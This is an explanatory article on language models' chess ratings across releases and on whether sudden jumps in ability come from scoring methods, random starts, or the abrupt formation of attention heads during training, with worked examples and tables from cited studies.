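Prompt format explained part of the difference between models. Willison (2024) reported in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that Dynomight found models played much worse when the game was presented as a conversation instead of a text to continue. After a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Chat training had therefore not erased all of GPT-4o's chess skill, and a commenter in *Rauno's Shortform* had heard that a little further training could bring such skill back.

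Training data probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI has said GPT-4's training text included chess games by players rated above 1800, but GPT-4 still played illegal moves.

Even the ranking of the chat models depended on the test. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles and GPT-4 solved 19.5%, which looks like rapid progress. But in ChessBenchLLM's full games, the two are about equal, and both do far worse than the random mover.

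### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, played better. In a test by Kolasani and colleagues, 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games against an opponent that chose moves at random. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games. Against a chess engine, o3 at low effort played at a rating of only 758.

In August 2025 o3 also won a chess tournament for general AI models. VnExpress' *ChatGPT defeats Grok 4 to win chess tournament for AI* reported that o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final, and suggested that online players rated 2000 or lower might struggle against it. The Spectator's chess column called the general quality of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

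ChessBenchLLM puts o3 at 1334, so estimates for this one model range from 758 to about 2000. They come from different reasoning settings and different pools of opponents, and *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns against comparing ratings across pools. It is safer to follow a single scale:

| Player | Released | Moves legal at first try | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | Nov 2022 | 47.8% | −500 | 299 |
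| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 86.9% | 6 | 204 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sept 2023 | 99.6% | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 83.5% | −53 | 211 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 92.9% | 148 | 83 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 99.2% | 1334 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | Nov 2025 | 99.7% | 1430 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 99.7% | 1963 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb 2026 | 99.7% | 2178 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | Apr 2026 | 96.8% | 501 | 55 |
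| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sept 2026 | 99.5% | 1996 | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 99.8% | 2243 | 13 |
| *Random legal moves* | | 100% | 400 (fixed) | |
| *Maia-1900* | | 100% | 1816 (fixed) | |

The negative ratings are not errors: a model that keeps forfeiting games through illegal moves ends up below a program that never makes one.

The best model's 2243 corresponds to very roughly 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which would make it a strong club player. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated a similar rating of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, after 32 games against eight engines. It rates the median grandmaster at 2730 and the median FIDE Master, a lower title, at 2470. It also rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, nearly 500 points above the model's ChessBenchLLM rating at the same reasoning effort,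 so all these ratings are uncertain.

Puzzles that had not been published before were harder for the models. For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five experienced players tried samples of about twenty puzzles, which were slightly harder than the full set. The best two solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%.

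### A language model with a chess engine inside

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a much stronger player, Queen, by connecting a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero. Queen writes out a move and the reasons for it. In each round of training, Queen explained the positions that its candidate moves would lead to, another model combined those explanations, and Queen trained on the result. Its rating was 1782 after the initial training, then 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697 after seven further rounds, so it improved fairly steadily in moderate steps, with one drop.

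The starting point depended on the borrowed network, which has a rating of 2987 according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written list of the pieces, the language model lost all 32 of its games after the initial training, instead of reaching a rating of 1782. Queen shows what a language model can do with a specialist network attached, but it is weak evidence of how well general models play by themselves.

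### Was the improvement gradual or sudden?

Language models' chess improved both suddenly and by small steps, and some models played worse than earlier ones. The best rating in ChessBenchLLM's table rose from 6 to 1643 within six months in 2023, then did not rise again for 26 months, until Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November 2025. The gains since then have been within the margins of error.

Counting only chat models, chess ability jumped in April 2025. The best rating had risen from 6 in March 2023 to 253 in February 2025, set by Gemini 2.0 Flash. At that rate, about 129 points a year, it would have reached 274 by April. Instead o3 reached 1334, roughly eight years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula. Given the uncertainty in o3's rating alone, the lead could be anywhere from about six to ten years. There is no discontinuity if the record includes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played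 better than o3.

A good part of o3's leap came from forfeiting less often for illegal moves. GPT-4 tried an illegal move about once in 8 moves, o1 once in 14 and o3 once in 125. The same model can also play much better with more reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at its minimal setting, 649 at low and 1866 at medium, which takes it from below the random mover to club strength.

The clearest reversal after 2023 is in OpenAI's series. GPT-5.1 was rated 1430 in November 2025, but GPT-5.5, released five months later, has never been rated much above 500 at any setting. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra then more than made up the loss. GPT-5.5 may have played badly only with this benchmark's prompts, as GPT-4o did with Dynomight's first prompts. Still, anyone using chess to track OpenAI's progress that spring would have concluded that its models were getting worse.

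Chess has a fine scale and opponents of every strength, so it can reveal jumps and reversals that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But it is a poor guide to a model's other abilities, and Epoch AI calls its broader significance low. A good result also may not come from the model's own play. In Anand's *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600*, ChatGPT beat several of Stockfish's easier levels, but according to its explanation afterwards, it had written a program to choose the moves.

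Chess also suits text models unusually well because so many games exist as text. A company may greatly change its model's chess rating, with little effect on the model's other abilities, by adding more games to the training data, keeping only those by strong players, or leaving games out. Many jobs have no comparable archive of good work, so a model's progress at chess is weak evidence about when it will be able to do those jobs.

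## How can steady improvement look like a jump on a test?

Language models' chess ratings rose in leaps, with pauses and reversals in between. Their training loss is much better behaved. When researchers train a series of models that differ mainly in size, the loss falls along a smooth curve, so they can use small models to predict the loss of a large one. The formula for such a curve is a scaling law. In its simplest form it is

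L(N) = (N / c)^α

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. The constant c is the size at which the loss would be 1. α is negative, so larger models have lower losses, and it sets how quickly the loss falls. If α were −0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters would have half the loss, whether the smaller model had ten million parameters or ten billion. (For ordinary text the real decline is much slower.) Other versions replace N with the amount of training text or computation, or add a minimum that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable.

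The formula has no jumps, but *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described models whose specific abilities were unpredictable even though their overall loss was predictable.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. On a graph of score against model size, the line stays near the chance baseline up to some size and then climbs well above that baseline. Extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

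Many of the examples came from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved problems of the same kind. The models included GPT-3 (OpenAI's successor to GPT-2), DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's PaLM.

| Task | Near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic problems | GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | models of about 10 billion or fewer | Chinchilla, 70 billion; GPT-3, 175 billion; Gopher, 280 billion |
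| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | smaller Gopher models | Gopher, 280 billion |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3, 175 billion; Chinchilla, 70 billion | PaLM, 540 billion |

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe a steep rise in scores on three-digit addition, from 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. They object to calling this rise emergence. In physics, the word means that a system of many parts can be described in a new and simpler way, whether or not the change is abrupt. For example, engineers can describe water by its pressure and flow without tracking molecules.

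The Word in Context test shows how flat scores can mislead experts. When the largest version of GPT-3 failed it, the developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and proposed trying a different one. PaLM later passed without the major changes they had suggested, mostly because it was larger.

Many tasks still improved without a jump. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and listed nearly sixty that improved smoothly, including one on tracking the pieces in a chess game. They listed about 25 on which scores jumped with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA models (LaMDA was another Google series), and more on which scores jumped only with PaLM. The model size at which an ability appeared also varied. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did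 not.

### How scoring can create a jump

Many tests give credit only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, it completes n steps with probability

p^n

If a task has 20 steps and the model has an independent probability p of getting each one right, it gets all 20 right 12% of the time when p is 0.90, 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99. An improvement of nine percentage points on single steps therefore takes the model from usually failing the task to usually completing it.

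The same arithmetic helps to explain OpenAI's chess results. If a game lasted 40 moves and the first illegal attempt lost it, GPT-4, with 86.9% of its moves legal at the first try, would get through about 0.4% of its games. By the same calculation, o1 would get through 5% and o3 73%. (With a retry allowed, the real models forfeited less often than this.)

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) connected this arithmetic to the scaling law. Loss is the average of −log p for the correct token, so a model with loss L gives the correct token a probability of roughly e^(−L). Its chance of getting n tokens right in a row is about e^(−nL). The table below uses invented numbers for a five-token answer and assumes that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

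| Parameters | Loss | One token right | All five right | Average number wrong out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

Someone who tested only the two smallest models for complete answers would see almost no progress, even though counting wrong tokens would show steady progress from the start.

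The formula predicts the real addition scores surprisingly well. If accuracy is e^(−nL), then minus the logarithm of accuracy should follow a scaling law too. A scaling law fitted to the two smaller models' scores (1% and 8%) predicts about 72% for the largest model, which actually scored 80%. A straight line through the same two scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts about 32%. But the scaling law was fitted to only two points, with hindsight, and the result is fragile, because the prediction would have been 56% if the smallest model had scored 2% instead of 1%. Mistakes in addition are also not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede for their model in general.

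A pass mark can have a similar effect on a task with only one step. On a multiple-choice question, a model usually gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose four successive models give the right option probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, and give a tempting wrong option 40%, 36%, 32% and 28%. The models score 0, 0, 0 and 1. On a long test, models start to get different questions right at different model sizes, which smooths the total score, but less so if many questions are about equally hard.

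Early progress can also be too small for the test to detect. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90% chance of solving none out of a hundred, in which case it gets the same score as a model that cannot do the task at all. Guessing adds more noise on multiple-choice tests. On a hundred questions with four options each, pure guessing typically scores from 17% to 33%, so a model whose true level is 30% may not stand out from guessing, though it would with ten thousand questions. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues counted as emergent had only 32 questions.

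### Rescoring the jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. With exact matching, accuracy on the longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. The other score was token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On that measure, the models improved smoothly.

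They then generated more test problems and went back to exact matching. Even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^n predicts. This is good evidence that the small models had some of the skill, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth throughout, because they tested no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

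"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined which metrics, or ways of scoring, produced jumps on BIG-Bench. For each combination of task, metric and model series, it divided the total change in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. The result is high when one step is much larger than the others. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Of the cases of emergence that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% used exact matching or multiple-choice marking.

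That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, since these are very common ways to mark a test and would account for many of the cases anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues' second check, on the LaMDA models, is more convincing. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. Some other jumps may have been luck, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 series of models give up to 88,000 graphs in which to find one.

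Finally, they made jumps appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed photographs and then rebuilt them. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the number of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Another set classified handwritten characters. Its accuracy rose gradually when each character was scored separately, but suddenly when the networks had to classify several in a row correctly to earn a point.

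### Jumps that survive a change of score

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the scoring, not that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Wei and colleagues had already tested measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, on three BIG-Bench tasks, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these measures also change abruptly. With BLEU, for example, one wrong word prevents a match for every sequence of words that contains it. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token, such as from 5% to 10%, made BIG-Bench's version of ROUGE fall sharply.

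Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks, the loss improved even while ordinary scores were stuck near chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But on the three tasks where models had to write an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where the score rose sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports something similar for MMLU and C-Eval, a pair of exam-style benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after training loss fell below a threshold.

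This seems to conflict with the LaMDA result, though the tests were different and the later work plotted scores against loss instead of model size. A bend is also a weaker claim than a leap, because it is closer to a trend break than to a discontinuity.

Luck in training can produce larger jumps. A network's parameters start at random values, and on some tasks these values decide whether a model does well or badly, with few results in between, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). As models get larger, the share that do well rises continuously. But a company that trains one expensive model at each size may see a failure followed by a success. The pattern also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, so partial credit does not remove it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces some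 of this luck to abrupt changes inside a network during training.

A few thresholds may be absolute. A language model processes text through a fixed number of layers, one after another. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, and no choice of metric can show partial ability below that minimum. It is less clear how often such thresholds matter outside purpose-built tasks, because a model that writes down intermediate results can spread a calculation over many passes through the same layers.

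### When only a complete answer is useful

Partial credit shows whether a skill is improving, but a partly correct answer may not help the person using the model. For example, a bank account number with one wrong digit is no more useful than one with five wrong digits.

Before the dispute over metrics began, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, doubted that larger models would gain much in abstract reasoning. A commenter called janus expected more, including sudden jumps in ability even if accuracy on single steps rose smoothly. One reason was that a model's work on some tasks is nearly worthless until it is good enough. The other was that errors compound over long tasks. If a task takes 100 tokens and any bad token ruins it, a model that gets 90% of tokens right succeeds about 0.003% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about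 90%.

nostalgebraist had not considered the argument and raised a good objection. Writing ordinary text also takes many steps, so why does its quality improve smoothly? Part of the answer was that a word can be slightly odd without ruining a paragraph. Another part was that ordinary text is easy, so even small models choose an acceptable next token nearly every time. The argument therefore applies only while growth is carrying a model through the critical range, such as from 90% to 99.9%. nostalgebraist thought that this must happen at some point for any task with many steps, and wondered whether researchers could make any ability appear suddenly by forcing models to use it several times in a row. Schaeffer and colleagues later did this with handwritten characters.

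The objection narrows janus's argument but doesn't refute it. When work has to be entirely right, the jump in usefulness is real even if the model itself improved steadily. Tasks also differ in length and in how much error they allow, so they would become possible at different times. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a 20-step job 82% of the time but a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. This is one reason to measure progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

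The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent, and janus thought they nearly were for GPT-3, because each mistake became part of the text the model was continuing. Suppose instead that a model gets 90% of steps right, then finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. It effectively gets 99% of steps right, which raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. A model that learned to check its work could therefore become useful suddenly without getting better at the steps themselves.

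### Predicting when an ability will appear

If smooth progress underlies a jump, researchers should be able to use it to predict the jump. They have had some success, mostly with tasks chosen in advance.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to predict when models will become able to do a task from a prompt, using models still too weak to do it. The researchers trained these weaker models further on examples of the task, which made the ability appear earlier, at a higher training loss. They varied the number of examples to estimate the loss at which the ability would appear without this extra training. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the estimate was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability actually appeared. How much computation that error represents depends on how quickly the loss falls. If ten times as much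 computation lowers the loss by 0.3, the error is roughly a factor of two.

Individual tasks are generally much harder to predict than averages. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that average error over a group of benchmarks was predictable, but predictions for each benchmark were much noisier. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable scaling law for most of the tasks it examined. Some scores jumped, some showed no trend, and some got worse before they got better.

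A newer approach gives models partial credit for following someone else's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave a model expert solutions and checked how highly it ranked each of the expert's tokens. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the next step of the solution when given the earlier ones. They used the first 80,000 training steps of one model to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many.

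| Basis of the forecast | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error | Benchmarks on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following expert solutions | 2.4 | 6.9 | 5 of 10 |
| Amount of computation | 5.5 | 12.9 | 2 of 10 |
| Training loss on general text | 5.9 | 13.1 | 3 of 10 |

The new method more than halved the average error, but one older method did better on half of the benchmarks, and nobody could have known in advance which half. Patel and colleagues tested these forecasts on a single model with 7 billion parameters, and only on fairly simple multiple-choice tests. They also forecast a later score rather than the point at which an ability first rises above chance.

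Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when very small networks would learn to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier appearance and copying what came next. Thirty networks that differed only in their random starts acquired this simple ability after anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. A simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, always formed first. Howe measured the delay between this mechanism and the copying ability in half of the networks, then predicted a window about 300 steps wide for each of the other fifteen. All fifteen acquired the ability within their windows. The typical warning was 975 steps, compared with only 50 from watching for a drop in training loss.

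The rule then passed two tests with settings fixed in advance, getting 10 out of 10 networks right with a wider design and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. It failed when Howe built a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason, raising false alarms for all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Requiring a second warning sign removed the false alarms. Howe could choose these signs because researchers already knew which mechanism comes before copying, but nobody knows what to look for with most of the abilities that people worry about in large models.

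## Do abilities form suddenly while a model is being trained?

Comparing finished models shows little about what happened inside them during training. Researchers study this by saving copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and testing each one. They can also track the probability that each checkpoint gives to the right answer. This probability can rise by any amount, so a jump in it can't be caused by grading answers as pass or fail. Some abilities appear abruptly even on this measure.

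### How a model continues a repeated pattern

The best-studied case is the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, which Howe's small networks learned in a simple form. This ability depends on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one. These weights, called the head's attention pattern, add up to 1, and the head brings in information from each token in proportion to its weight. One head may put nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another spreads it evenly. Each layer has several heads, and later layers can use the information that earlier layers brought in.

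Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads together predict "Dursley". A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a copying head in a later layer (Olsson and colleagues call it an induction head) gives most of its weight to tokens that followed "Mrs" before, which makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token. The pair can continue any repeated sequence, even one made of random tokens, because it matches tokens instead of relying on memorised phrases.

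Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this benefit from context appeared in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before the window, perplexity was at most about 14% lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 33% lower, and it stayed near that level for the rest of training. Copying heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the total training loss. The change also made some predictions worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became less likely to predict the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

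In small models, copying heads clearly caused much of the improvement. Removing them from trained models greatly reduced the benefit from context. One-layer models normally gain little from context, because a copying head needs the records made in an earlier layer, but they did gain from it when the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use the previous token directly. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement, sometimes based on only 15 checkpoints.

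This is about the closest example in the research to a sudden gain in general ability, since it improved predictions in all kinds of text. But in the large models it happened only 1 to 2% of the way through training, when they still had most of their learning to do.

### Jumps inside the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues looked for such jumps in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size with different random starts.

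They gave the models four small tasks: finishing the second copy of a string of tokens, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, supplying the next number in a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. In the last task, for example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". The researchers counted a task as learned once the model gave the right token the highest probability.

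The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. Each step adjusts all the parameters once. So the rise was quick compared with the whole run, but it may have been fairly gradual from step to step.

Larger models learned to copy the string earlier on average. All twenty models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, while some of the smaller ones never did. Models of the same size, trained on the same kind of text, learned it at very different times.

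Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention patterns explained the jump. They gave the same text to the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later checkpoint and recorded how much more probable the right answer became. They repeated this for every head, then replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together. This gave the earlier checkpoint the ability and recovered most of the jump in probability.

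All the other parameters came from the earlier checkpoint, so that checkpoint must already have had most of what the task needed, apart from the right attention patterns. No single head was enough. The copying task, for instance, needed both a previous-token head and a copying head, and before the jump both spread their attention weights almost evenly. Because the two checkpoints were neighbours, the test does not show how much earlier in training the model had learned the rest of what it needed.

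To study why an attention pattern might form suddenly, Baherwani and colleagues trained networks on rows of coloured cells, in which each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As rows got longer, the networks had to find the relevant three cells among more candidates, and the loss stayed flat for longer before it dropped. With 512 cells to a row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. Extra attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one gave the network another chance to find the right pattern.

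Baherwani and colleagues took their main measurements on a single example of each task. When they tried several examples of the copying task, a model learned them at different times, even though it used many of the same heads. The average probability over many examples would therefore rise more gradually than the probability for any one example.

### Random starts

In several experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that some random starts led to success and others to failure. In one, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. As network size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while average accuracy rose much more smoothly.

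Training hundreds of full language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model with 500 million parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

When exam questions made up 5% of the training text, most of the models scored close to zero, below the 25% expected by chance, because they did not answer in multiple-choice form. At 10%, some still scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every model scored around chance or better. A version three times as large reached that level at 10%.

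The split here mostly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format, so it is weak evidence about sudden gains in knowledge. Replacing the last layers also introduces much less randomness than starting a whole model from random numbers.

The split was clearer in a grammar experiment, in which researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions using examples that fitted two different rules. Most of the six-layer networks learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. The three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

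### Grokking

Grokking is another kind of sudden learning that people often confuse with these jumps. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations and was tested on the other half. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the unseen ones, it showed little progress until about 100,000 steps, and it got nearly all of them right only after close to a million.

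In abrupt learning, as in the Pythia models, the training loss on a task falls suddenly because the model has just learned to do it. In grokking, the training loss is already close to its minimum when performance suddenly improves on examples outside the training set. The network has memorised its training examples and only later learns a rule that also works on new ones. Someone watching only the training loss could miss this change.

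Whether the rise looks sudden also depends on the scale of the graph. On a logarithmic time scale, accuracy on unseen equations seems to jump. On an ordinary scale, the climb between 100,000 and a million steps could take up as much as nine-tenths of the run.

The long delay occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to find the rule. With more examples, accuracy on unseen equations lagged less behind accuracy on the training equations. Language models train on far more text than they can memorise, so this version of grokking probably matters less for them. However, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) examines whether they learn some grammar with a similar delay.

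### How many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

If models learn skills abruptly, why does their total loss follow a smooth scaling law? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. In their model, text prediction consists of separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most commonly needed skills first, because those reduce the loss most. If the skills are numbered from commonest to rarest, the share of text that needs skill k follows a power law:

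share(k) = A / k^(1+β)

Here β is a positive constant, and A makes the shares add up to 1. Once a network has learned the first n skills, the loss that it could still remove is roughly proportional to

1 / n^β

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large can hold twice as many skills, which leads to a scaling law for model size.

Suppose, for example, that β is 1, that each piece of text needs exactly one skill, and that the network's loss on that text is 1 before it learns the skill and 0 afterwards. The share of text that needs skill k is then about 0.61/k². Suppose also that the network takes 1,000 steps to learn the most common skill, and proportionally longer to learn rarer ones.

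| Skills learned | Text that needs the newest skill | Training steps | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1,000 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 15% | 4,000 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 16,000 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 100,000 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 10 million | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 1 billion | 0.00061 |

The first few skills each visibly lower the total loss. By the hundredth, each new skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, so a graph of the total looks smooth. But for someone who needs only skill 100, the model goes from useless to perfect when it learns that skill. Real language is much less concentrated in a few skills. Michaud and colleagues estimated β at about 0.083 from the Pythia models, which means a network has to learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its remaining loss.

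They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to classify the sum of three particular digits, out of a string of 100 zeros and ones, as odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each one, while the total loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language is much weaker. On some tokens, the Pythia models' loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills at once, but they admit that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn comes in separate pieces. Their theory also predicts that loss falls more slowly with training steps than with model size, whereas *Physics of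 Skill Learning* (2025) argues that published results fit equal rates better.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found more direct evidence that a total can hide jumps. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers, then grouped examples whose loss changed at the same times. These groups matched the digit's position in the answer. When they also separated the loss changes by the direction the parameters were moving, they found another skill, carrying a digit, that didn't show up in the ordinary loss curves.

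Jumps in separate abilities are more likely to show up in the total loss if they happen at the same time. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares training runs of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In the ordinary run, BERT's use of short and long stretches of context improved at about the same time, and the loss fell steeply. When the researchers suppressed the attention patterns that track grammar, the improvements came one after another and the loss fell much more gradually. However, the ordinary run's checkpoints were further apart by the time its improvements happened, which may have made them look more simultaneous than they were.

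A jump in general ability would need many skills to form at about the same time, but in larger models they seem to form at different times during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. The models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between models. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The models mostly learned combined tasks after the simpler tasks that made them up, so the skills are not as independent as Michaud and colleagues assumed. Liu and colleagues tested the models only about every 20 billion tokens, so their results are better evidence of the order in which skills formed than of how abruptly each one did.

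The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied were also smaller than the largest GPT-2, and the tasks were elementary. Their results show that gradual overall improvement can include sudden gains, but they are not evidence that a model will suddenly become good at everything.

### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning. A model tries many problems, a program usually checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful attempts. If a model never succeeds at a problem, this method has nothing to reinforce. Once it starts to succeed, each success makes the next one more likely, so progress could plausibly be slow for a long time and then very fast.

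A model's average score over many problems mostly changes smoothly during training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the share of problems solved follows a predictable S-shaped curve when plotted against computation on a logarithmic scale. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 hours of chip time, so it cannot rule out early jumps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves reliably predicted results in mathematics up to twice the computation already used, but that coding and planning were less regular.

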